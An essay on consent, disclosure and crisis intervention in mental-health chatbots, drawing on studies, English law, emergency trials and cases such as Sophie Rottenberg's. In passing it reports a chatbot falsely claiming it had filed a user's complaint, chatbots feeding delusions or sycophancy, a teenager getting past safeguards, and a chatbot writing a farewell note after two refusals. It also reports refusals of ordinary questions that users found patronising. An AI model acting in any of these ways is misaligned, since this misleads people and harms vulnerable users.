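Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to sleep better, then mentions that he has dreaded every morning since his divorce. The company asks him, in a one-line notice, whether it may keep this part of the conversation. If he ignores the notice and goes on typing, the chatbot answers as before.

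Under this design, a company could still store some sensitive information without permission. Besides crisis messages, it could briefly keep other mental health disclosures in encrypted storage so that staff could investigate if someone reported harm.

These tiers cover data but don't address reliance. Leila could fully understand the storage notice and still believe that the chatbot knows her medical history. She would benefit more from Liu and Liu's separate suggestion that warnings and referrals should become stronger as the risk rises, without interrupting routine support.

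They also think the tiers suit health products better than general-purpose chatbots, where a company would have to scan everyone's conversations for health content. This is a serious limitation because many distressed people use general-purpose chatbots. American laws on AI companions already require some scanning for suicidal thoughts, but scanning for every mention of low mood would go much further.

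A short notice is useful only if people understand it. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support to rate privacy controls in imagined conversations. Being able to delete things made people most willing to confide, while "local-only processing" helped least, partly because people misunderstood it. One participant thought it meant picking up the conversation on another device. Kwesi and colleagues would replace the phrase with "Your conversations never leave your device" and show the technical details only to people who ask for them.

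The timing of disclosure matters as well as its wording. Wang and colleagues measured how much a model could infer from one conversation. They want privacy information to appear as a conversation becomes more sensitive, because users can't foresee at sign-up what a chat will reveal.

### Role induction, feedback and complaints

A therapist explains the relationship at the first session. Pendse and colleagues would have a chatbot give a similar explanation when a user's questions turn to mental health or to broad philosophical topics. Such philosophical topics feature in some accounts of people becoming delusional. The chatbot would describe the support it can offer, how it produces its answers and where it cannot help, then ask what the user wants. It would add the reply to its standing instructions, so a woman who only wanted to be heard would not get a list of exercises the next night.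 Under Liu and Liu's tiers, the chatbot would need her permission to keep that preference overnight.

Human care offers some evidence that such explanations help. In *The effects of a pretreatment educational group programme on mental health treatment*, a randomised trial, some patients attended educational group sessions before outpatient treatment. Over 12 months, 3 of the 45 people in that group dropped out of treatment, compared with 11 of the 46 others. The estimated reduction in risk was 74 per cent, but with so few dropouts the true figure could be from 7 to 93 per cent. Group sessions also involve far more than a message on a screen. Still, the trial is a reason to doubt that explaining support before it begins necessarily drives people away.

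Pendse and colleagues also propose that the chatbot regularly ask the user which approaches help and which feel wrong, then adjust its support, as a psychiatrist adjusts a drug after asking the patient how it is working. The chatbot could show how the conversation might have gone under a different kind of therapy. The user could change the approach but not the safety limits, which the chatbot would state openly.

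Regular feedback has a small benefit in psychotherapy. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations and modestly reduced dropout. This means a randomly chosen patient whose treatment included feedback would do better than one whose treatment did not about 54% of the time. Other meta-analyses found effects ranging from negligible to medium.

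A chatbot would have to choose its questions carefully. If it asked Nadia which replies helped, she might well pick the ones that took her side against her sister, and the chatbot would become more sycophantic. It would get better information by asking whether she had slept or had spoken to anyone that week.

Pendse and colleagues also want a route for complaints, with a team that investigates harmful conversations and tells the user what went wrong. They describe a man who felt that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions of saving the world. When he tried to report this, the chatbot falsely indicated that it had filed a report for him, and the company's support team sent boilerplate replies. A working complaint route would also make it harder for a company to use consent as a waiver, because the company would have a record of known faults.

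### Explaining limits before a refusal

Many users discover a chatbot's limits only when it refuses to continue. *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about such refusals, then interviewed 6 users and 10 professionals. One user said a refusal felt like "losing a friend". Another told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, and it replied that it could not give medical advice. He felt patronised and began to wonder what the company would do with what he had typed.

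Users and professionals both wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people got deeply engaged. One user asked for something close to informed consent, even if it meant "forcing people through a brief explanation". A clinician likened this to telling all her patients that she must act if she fears they will kill themselves. Another wanted something like a medicine label, listing signs that the chatbot had stopped helping and begun to do harm.

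Participants also wanted a chatbot to check what a user meant before refusing, and to attribute any refusal to its own limitations rather than the user's behaviour. One user proposed a "listening mode" that would let people keep typing after the chatbot stopped giving its usual replies.

Explaining a chatbot's limits can also help people evade them. Pendse and colleagues describe a teenager who got around a chatbot's safeguards, obtained information about suicide and later took his own life. A company can reduce this risk by explaining what the chatbot will do in a crisis without listing the words that trigger a response. Joshua Enneking allegedly described his plan because he thought it would set off a safety procedure. He needed to know whether anyone would come to help him.

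### Leila's question in three versions

Suppose Leila tells a chatbot that her antidepressant makes her feel numb and asks whether she can stop taking it. In the calm version, she is planning ahead on a Saturday afternoon. In the distressed version, it is one in the morning, she has been crying for an hour, and she wants to stop tonight. The chatbot asks whether she is thinking about suicide, and she says no. In the crisis version, she says yes and that she is afraid of what she might do.

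| | Calm | Distressed | In crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | "Many people stop, usually by reducing the dose slowly with their prescriber. Stopping suddenly can make you ill or bring the depression back. I only know what you've typed, so I can't tell how risky it is for you. If you've stopped before, tell your prescriber what happened." | "That sounds like a horrible night. Two things matter right now. Stopping suddenly can make you ill, and I don't know your history, so I could be wrong about you. Please talk to a pharmacist before you change anything." | "Thank you for telling me. I'm an AI. Nobody is reading this and I can't send help. You can call or text 988 now, whichever is easier. If you've already hurt yourself or taken anything, call 911." |
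| Later | Permission to store the conversation | How people reduce the dose, why chatbots make mistakes, permission to store the conversation | Everything about the antidepressant, permission to store the conversation |
| One question | "What might your prescriber know that would change my answer?" | "If you stopped and felt ill tomorrow, what would you do?" | "Who could come and be with you tonight?" |

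The distressed and crisis replies contain fewer facts because stress impairs working memory most when people have a lot to remember. *Breaking Bad News in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports that patients may forget up to two-thirds of the information that comes with bad news. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions, who frequently found long chatbot replies overwhelming, especially when anxious.

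Both of these replies open with an acknowledgement. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* covers experiments in which supportive wording calmed people who watched a doctor give bad news, at least by one physical measure. Its effect on recall is uncertain. One sentence of sympathy therefore seems worth including, but it can't replace the facts.

In the crisis version, the chatbot gives Leila a number and explains why she needs it. Ajmani and colleagues note that crisis lines reduce immediate risk for people who call, but that few people call when a number appears without context. The chatbot also lets her choose between calling and texting, following a clinician's suggestion in *Beyond the Single Turn* that choosing between two services reminds people they still have some control.

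Each question requires Leila to work something out, because people who can repeat the facts on a consent form often can't say what those facts imply. If she answers "I'd ask you" in the distressed version, or "you're here" in the crisis version, she has not understood what the chatbot cannot do. The chatbot should then explain again in different words, but it should not make help depend on a correct answer.

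Emergency medicine has a precedent for postponing the rest of the disclosure. Swedish heart-attack patients heard a short explanation before joining a trial and signed the consent form after their procedure. But they were still in hospital then, whereas Leila may never open the chatbot again, so it should postpone only information that doesn't affect what she does tonight.

If she does return, she may not want to talk about that night. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of when chatbots should bring up sensitive subjects again, warns that following up can undermine the autonomy of people who have chosen not to revisit an experience. The chatbot could offer "some information about how I work that you haven't seen yet", without mentioning the crisis, and let her decline.

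### What could go wrong

To adapt its disclosure, the chatbot has to detect the user's state, and detection produces many false alarms and some misses. A false alarm does little harm if a calm user gets a short reply and can ask for more. A miss is worse, because someone in crisis could get four sentences about reducing a dose. The chatbot can limit both errors by asking instead of guessing, as it did when it asked Leila about suicide. Asking would also help with things that have little to do with distress. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) describes a workshop with 13 young adults, one of whom, an international student, found ChatGPT's advice too general because it "didn't ask about my background".

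Extra steps may also drive people away when they most need support. In Kwesi and colleagues' study, people thought a second login step protected them about as well as deletion, but it did much less to make them willing to use the chatbot. One participant observed that logging in takes more energy "when you're depressed". These were reactions to imagined situations, but they are a good reason to put the explanation in a reply the user wants anyway rather than on a page that blocks the conversation.

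People may take even a gentle explanation as rejection. A professional in *Beyond the Single Turn* thought a hopeless person would probably read a refusal as "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Staying in the conversation and keeping a warm tone should help, but warmth can hide what is happening. One user preferred blunt refusals because she could recognise them, whereas softer ones "camouflaged" the change and spoiled the voice she relied on. A chatbot that shortens its answers without saying so, because someone seems fragile, could cause the same resentment. It would be more honest to say "I'm keeping this short, but ask me for more whenever you like".

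The hardest objection to answer is that adaptation gives companies an excuse to tell vulnerable people less. A company could decide, even sincerely, that a distressed user is in no state to hear that it profits from her attention or may train models on her messages. In the simulation that Derry and colleagues cite, doctors were less willing to share a prognosis with a distressed patient, even though they had nothing to gain from withholding it.

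A fixed minimum would limit this. Every user would see the same few facts when a conversation turned to mental health, medication or self-harm, and adaptation could change only what came after them. For a service with no human monitoring, the minimum might read:

"I'm an AI. Nobody is reading this as you type, and I can't send help. I can be wrong about you, because I only know what you've told me. You can call or text 988 to reach a person now."

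The wording would have to change if staff reviewed conversations or the company could alert a relative or the police, because people need to know that before they confide. Everything else, including what the company stores and how it makes money, could wait, but users should be able to see it whenever they ask. The company should also record what it postponed and whether it ever disclosed it. An investigator could then check both the minimum disclosure and the delays without establishing how any user felt.

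Even a minimal disclosure has risks. A suicidal person may most need to know that the AI can't send help, but saying so could also sound like abandonment. Only a test with distressed people would show whether the disclosure helps more than it harms.

### What researchers have tested, and what a trial could measure

So far, researchers have mostly asked people what they want. The participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* asked for early explanations but did not try them, and Kwesi and colleagues' participants rated descriptions of controls. Liu and Liu have not tested their tiers with users, and Pendse and colleagues have not tested their proposals. The trials of education before treatment and of regular feedback measured outcomes, but in care provided by people.

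A chatbot company could run a trial with adults who agree to take part at sign-up, when most of them are calm. It would randomly assign them to one of three groups:

- The usual disclaimer under the text box.
- The fixed minimum, inside the conversation.
- The fixed minimum, followed by information that adapts as it did for Leila.

Comparing the disclaimer with the fixed minimum would show whether moving a few facts into the conversation helps, and comparing the fixed minimum alone with the adaptive version would show whether adaptation adds anything. All three groups would get the same crisis help. The same detector would run for everyone, even where it changed nothing on the screen, so that researchers could compare people at the same point in similar conversations.

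Liu and Liu warn against judging a design by how many people click "agree". They would measure comprehension, confidence in the decision, burden and abandonment. Four outcomes matter most for this trial.

- Understanding: a day later, participants say what the chatbot could do if they were in danger. Raters who do not know the groups score the answers.
- Distress: participants rate it from 0 to 10 before the conversation, straight after it and the next day.
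- Abandonment: the company counts people who leave soon after the information appears and do not return within a week.
- Help-seeking: a month later, participants report whether they contacted a friend, a professional or a crisis line.

Abandonment is easy to misread, because someone may close the app to ring her sister, as the chatbot suggested. Researchers would need to combine abandonment data with the answers about help-seeking. They would also have to plan for people who never reply, since those who felt rejected may be the least likely to answer a survey. Pendse and colleagues suggest adding two existing questionnaires, the State Hope Scale to measure people's sense of agency and the Program Feedback Scale to measure whether they find the support acceptable.

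The trial would need more people to rule out harm than to detect a benefit. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer the understanding question correctly after the fixed minimum and 70 per cent after the adaptive version. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 360 answers per group. If 10 per cent of people normally abandon the conversation, ruling out a rise of more than three percentage points would take about 1,240 people per group. These rates are invented, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could recruit groups of this size quickly. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if distress or self-harm rose in any group.

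The researchers should decide in advance what would count as success. A reasonable standard is that users understand more than they would with the fixed minimum alone, with no meaningful rise in distress or abandonment and no fall in help-seeking. If the adaptive version does not meet this standard, the company should give everyone the fixed minimum, regardless of their emotional state.

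## What may be done without consent when capacity is in doubt?

Some users will be unable to decide even after a clear explanation. Doctors often meet patients in this position and have several ways to respond, most of which do not involve overriding the patient's wishes.

Aliyev and colleagues use the case of Mr Smith to illustrate the problem. He is a 32-year-old who comes to hospital with pneumonia about a week after a suicide attempt. He came because trouble breathing frightened him, but he tells the staff that perhaps he should have stayed at home and died. The hospital's computer system won't process his admission until a doctor records whether to resuscitate him if his heart stops. When the doctor mentions life-saving treatment, he says that his life isn't worth saving.

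### From helping someone decide to deciding for them

The doctor should start by helping Mr Smith make the decision himself, which is called supported decision-making. She might give him oxygen and let him rest, explain resuscitation in simpler words, or ask whether he would like a friend to join them. The friend can help him think, but Mr Smith still makes the decision.

If that fails, the doctor can postpone any decision that isn't urgent. The pneumonia needs treatment now, but a young man's heart is unlikely to stop, so the decision about resuscitation can probably wait. Aliyev and colleagues want hospital systems to let doctors leave the resuscitation entry blank while a patient's capacity is uncertain. English law also encourages waiting, because the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone deciding on another person's behalf to consider whether that person is likely to regain capacity,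 and when.

Mr Smith might also have written an advance directive, or instructions for his treatment, while he was well. Hill Dickinson's *The Mental Health Bill* explains that in England an advance decision about physical treatment is binding if it meets the statutory requirements. Similar decisions about mental health treatment have not been binding in the same way for people under the Mental Health Act 1983. The Mental Health Act 2025, in provisions headed *Help and information for patients*, requires health services to help people write "advance choice documents". According to NHS Providers, clinicians will have to take these documents into account and give a reason if they don't follow one, so the documents won't be binding. These duties are not among the few parts of the act that took effect in February 2026, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*,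 which reports no timetable for the rest.

If there are no instructions, someone else has to decide. Aliyev and colleagues conclude that Mr Smith lacks capacity for decisions about his survival, because he refuses treatment out of a feeling of worthlessness, which is a symptom of depression. They would contact a surrogate to decide on his behalf. The surrogate should choose what Mr Smith would have wanted, and consider his best interests only if nobody can work that out. This need not lead to more treatment, since the surrogate may know of a religious belief or an undisclosed illness that explains the refusal.

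If Mr Smith collapsed before anyone reached a surrogate, the doctors could treat him under the emergency exception. It applies when a patient cannot decide, delay would cause serious harm, and the doctors know of no valid refusal. It covers only treatment that cannot wait, so the doctors could not use it to decide the rest of his psychiatric care while he was unconscious.

### What agreement afterwards proves

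Researchers can use a similar exception in emergency trials. In HEAT-PPCI, a British heart-attack trial, researchers enrolled patients without consent and sought it the next day, when 4 of 1,829 patients refused.

The HEAT-PPCI investigators had reasonable arguments for delaying consent. According to The Hospitalist, one of them, Adeel Shahzad, told a critic that informed consent was not possible when patients were in pain, might be under the influence of drugs, and had their procedure an average of 29 minutes after arrival. The bioethicist David Shaw defended the trial in Cardiovascular News' *Use of delayed consent in HEAT-PPCI was “entirely ethical”*. He pointed out that doctors normally choose between the trial's two drugs without involving the patient, and that asking first could have delayed treatment. He also argued that patients who objected would have withdrawn, and only four did.

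The argument from the four refusals is by far the weakest. Dickert and Miller (2015), in *Involving patients in enrolment decisions for acute myocardial infarction trials*, point out that the patients had already received the drug and could decide only whether the researchers might collect follow-up data. Someone who would have refused to join the trial might see no reason to refuse that. In several recent trials that asked heart-attack patients for consent before enrolling them, 10 to 15 per cent declined, so HEAT-PPCI probably enrolled some people who would have said no.

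Some of those refusals might have reflected time pressure more than objection to the trial. Olsson and colleagues cite a study in which 61 per cent of the people who declined thought they had too little time to consider taking part, compared with 25 per cent of those who agreed. But some patients in HEAT-PPCI never had a chance to refuse. Healio (2014) reports that the ethics committees allowed the researchers to include data from patients who had died.

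The case for going ahead without consent must therefore depend on what was true beforehand, such as the urgency and the low risk. Even with that urgency, there was time for a brief question. Dickert and Miller wrote a script, which takes less than a minute to read, telling patients about the trial and letting them opt out. Sahan, Cowan and Sheehan (2025), in *The role of the enrolling clinician in emergency research*, accept the emergency exception but criticise the trial's policy of "Every Patient, Every Time". They want the doctor to judge whether each patient could be asked before applying the exception.

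A chatbot company could make the same mistake. Suppose it alerted users' relatives without permission, and 95 per cent of the users who answered a survey a month later approved. The survey would miss people who had closed their accounts, and it would not count those who had decided never to mention suicide to a chatbot again.

### Incapacity or predicted risk?

According to *Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment*, the two most common grounds for treating psychiatric patients against their will are imminent danger and an urgent need for hospital treatment. The psychiatrists Matthew Large and Christopher Ryan argue that clinicians may coerce a suicidal patient only if the patient lacks the capacity to make decisions about their own health and safety. They reject danger as the test, so they would let a patient who has capacity refuse help, however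 high the risk seems.

Their view rests partly on the value of autonomy and partly on how badly clinicians predict suicide. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Large and colleagues of 37 studies of psychiatric patients. Over about five years, 5.5 per cent of the patients classed as high-risk died by suicide, compared with 0.9 per cent of the others. About 95 per cent of the high-risk patients therefore did not die by suicide, and 44 per cent of the patients who did had not been classed as high-risk.

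A chatbot company deciding whether to send someone to a user's home is predicting what will happen that night. Predictions over such short periods are even less reliable than longer-term ones, because so few people die in that time. Using the accuracy found in the meta-analysis, Teismann and colleagues estimated that, for patients who had just left psychiatric hospital, each correct prediction by clinicians of suicide within a year would come with about 77 false alarms. For the first week, the figure would be about 660.

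One objection to Large and Ryan is that capacity is also hard to judge in a crisis. Hopelessness, tunnel vision and extreme psychological pain can affect how a person weighs the options, and clinicians disagree about when these amount to incapacity. So the rule may replace one unreliable judgement with another. Still, an assessor can test a judgement about capacity, unlike a prediction, by asking more questions.

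Capacity and suicidal intent can also change quickly. A woman who has capacity at ten in the evening may lose it by midnight, perhaps after drinking, and a chatbot company that treated the first assessment as final could miss the change.

The most serious objection is that death is irreversible. Wrongly detaining a woman who has capacity takes away her liberty for a time and perhaps her trust in anyone who offers help, whereas wrongly respecting the refusal of a woman who lacks capacity may result in her death. Some clinicians therefore apply a precautionary principle, under which a plausible and serious threat justifies action even when nobody can quantify it. But most people who seem severely suicidal will not die in the near future, so detaining people based on severity alone would mean detaining many unnecessarily.

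Teismann and colleagues combine these approaches by using the severity of a person's suicidal thoughts to help determine how much care to offer, and incapacity to determine when clinicians may take over. This seems right, with one addition for emergencies. When there is no time to assess the capacity of a person in grave danger, the irreversibility of death is a good reason to intervene briefly until someone can. It is a much weaker reason to keep overriding a person whom an assessor has found capable.

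### A ladder of interventions for chatbots

A chatbot cannot yet judge capacity reliably, so a company cannot apply Large and Ryan's rule directly to its users. But it can set the evidence it requires for an intervention according to how much control the intervention takes from the user. The table lists proposed requirements for five interventions, from mildest to most drastic.

| Intervention | Evidence of incapacity | Risk | Prior permission |
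|---|---|---|---|
| Changing tone | None | Any sign of distress | None |
| Offering resources | None | Possible danger | None |
| Declining a request | None | Serious harm if the chatbot complied | None |
| Alerting a chosen contact | None, if the user's permission still stands | Serious, in the view of a trained reviewer | From the user and the contact |
| Calling emergency services | Strong, unless there is no time to assess it | Grave and immediate | None, but users should know about it from the start |

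A company can offer a gentler tone or a crisis line number even when the evidence of incapacity is weak, because both leave every decision with the user. American companion chatbot laws already require crisis referrals.

A chatbot can decline a request without judging the user's capacity. Patients have a right to refuse treatment, but not a right to any treatment they ask for. Similarly, a chatbot can refuse to give information about suicide methods even to someone with full capacity, because that information could do harm. The refusal should cover only the harmful request. If the user also asks how to get through the night, the danger they are in is a reason to answer that question rather than end the conversation.

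Alerting a contact reveals something private, and the user's earlier permission makes that acceptable. Without it, an alert would need nearly as much justification as a call to emergency services, because a relative can also do harm or call the police.

If a man writes that he has seriously injured himself and then stops replying, he is much like an unconscious patient, and calling emergency services fits the emergency exception well. But a woman may have capacity if she is still replying, says she wants nobody to come and explains why, so someone trained should talk to her before anyone sends help against her wishes. People at high risk disagree about whether they would want an immediate handoff to a human, so the company should not assume that she would welcome one.

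Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, suggested to NPR that a trained human could join the conversation at some point and ask what was going on. This step would fit on the ladder between offering resources and alerting a contact. Its main value would be that a person could ask about the user's reasons before anyone overrides them. The user should be told that a human has joined and be free to leave.

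### Choosing a contact in advance

ChatGPT has had a feature of this kind since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to begin. Trained reviewers then aim to review the situation within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message explaining that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. The message includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

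OpenAI already sent similar alerts to parents with linked teenage accounts. The adult version works only with personal accounts and is available in most countries, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but shared no figures.

The feature respects consent well because both people agree beforehand and the user is warned before any alert. Its weaknesses come mostly from relying on that agreement. Wilcox pointed out that a user can switch to an account without a contact, and that an unanswered invitation could add to someone's distress. The contact may also be part of the crisis. One respondent in the study by Ajmani and colleagues had no support besides a boyfriend, and turned to AI because "It was him I was having problems with".

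Pendse and colleagues propose something closer to an advance directive. When someone starts using a chatbot for mental health support, it would ask them what behaviour might signal a crisis and what would help. They might ask for extra reality-checking, or for a nudge to speak to a friend if their messages suggested psychosis. The chatbot would also ask about their close companions and how they usually socialise, so that it could suggest those people later. It would offer all of this to everyone as an option, partly because some people with no history of psychosis have become delusional while using chatbots.

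These instructions could cover mania as well as suicide. Suppose Marcus, who has bipolar disorder, asks a chatbot while he is well to alert his brother if he seems manic. Six months later, he is barely sleeping and feels wonderful, and he tells the chatbot not to contact his brother.

The case for following the earlier instruction is strong because Marcus foresaw this objection and made the arrangement to deal with it. *Coercive Measures in Psychiatry* notes that autonomy can mean realising one's own priorities and values as well as having decisional capacity. In that sense, alerting his brother might respect Marcus's autonomy more than obeying him now would. But Marcus may have since fallen out with his brother, or he may just be happy after a bad year, and he could not have known about either when he wrote the instruction.

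In medicine, an advance decision normally takes effect only once the person has lost capacity, so a capable patient can always change their mind. If Marcus still has capacity, his objection should override his earlier instruction. If he has lost it, the earlier instruction is better evidence of what he wants. The company will often be unable to tell whether he has capacity.

Trusted Contact avoids this problem by letting users remove their contact at any time. That protects people who have changed their minds, but it also lets a person in crisis cancel the arrangement just when it was meant to help. A compromise would be to let users choose, while they are well, a delay of perhaps 24 hours before a removal takes effect. Anyone who felt unsafe with their contact would need a way to remove them at once, perhaps by switching to a second person named in advance. A binding delay seems acceptable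 for a message asking a brother to check in, but it would be much harder to defend for a police visit.

### Confidentiality and rescue

Sophie Rottenberg's case shows the conflict between keeping a confidence and getting help. By late 2024 she was living with her parents, who had helped her find a therapist and doctors. She also had ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, using a prompt she had found on Reddit, and told it that she was having suicidal thoughts. It recommended professional help, the 988 crisis line and a safety plan (a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact). She died in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found the conversations, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages.

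In a discussion with Crisis Now, her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, asked whether ChatGPT should have reported the danger to someone who could have intervened. In an essay in the AI Incident Database, she points out that confidentiality has limits for human therapists, whose codes of ethics put preventing suicide first. An alert might have reached her daughter's parents, who were living in the same house. Reiley also believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have been visible to other people.

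Rottenberg had a human therapist but did not tell the therapist she was suicidal. If she had expected ChatGPT to alert someone, she might have hidden it from the chatbot too. Trusted Contact did not exist yet, and it might not have helped, because she would have had to name someone she was hiding her thoughts from. But confiding in the chatbot did not get her the help she needed. Her case alone cannot show how most people would respond to a chatbot that might break a confidence.

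NPR's report does not establish whether she lacked capacity. Large and Ryan's rule would have required the company to have evidence that she lacked it before forcing help on her. Under the precautionary principle, the seriousness of what she wrote could have been enough. Both views would allow a trained person to read the conversation and speak to her. The chatbot twice refused to write a farewell note to her parents, then wrote one the third time she asked. Her first request was already a strong reason to involve a human.

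The chatbot could also have done more without breaking her confidence. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, said Rottenberg's reluctance to tell her therapist "really warranted an exploration of why". Whiteside saw shame in the messages and thought the chatbot could have told Rottenberg that many people in the same situation had found someone they could trust.

Reiley's essay raises the possibility of requiring a user to complete a safety plan before the chatbot continues "therapy". A plan is worth having, but someone who cannot face writing one might leave the conversation. The chatbot could instead offer to fill it in with the user, one question at a time, starting with the name of someone they could bear to tell.

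### A bridge to human help

This approach matches what Ajmani and colleagues learned from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis and from 16 mental health experts. They argue that a chatbot should be a bridge to human help. One respondent called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" after it calmed them enough to ring their regular therapist the next morning.

Helping users move towards human support matters because many people who contact a chatbot are not ready to contact a person. Ajmani and colleagues use a model of behaviour change in which people consider acting, then prepare, then act. A phone number is useful to someone who is ready to call, but someone who is still hesitating may need help working out whom to tell and what to say. One expert suggested asking whether the user had somewhere to go, or someone to see, for support the next day. Others proposed helping the user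 name people who might be supportive or practise the conversation.

After using the chatbot, 20 per cent of respondents sought professional care and 18 per cent talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 22 per cent tried a way of coping the chatbot had suggested. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one.

These figures do not show that the chatbot caused anyone to seek help, since some respondents might have done so anyway. Respondents described one memorable experience, and 79 per cent were satisfied with it, so the sample may be missing people whom a chatbot had failed. Only four said they had been actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. People in that much danger may need a human who can join the conversation before they feel ready to leave it, as well as human help afterwards.
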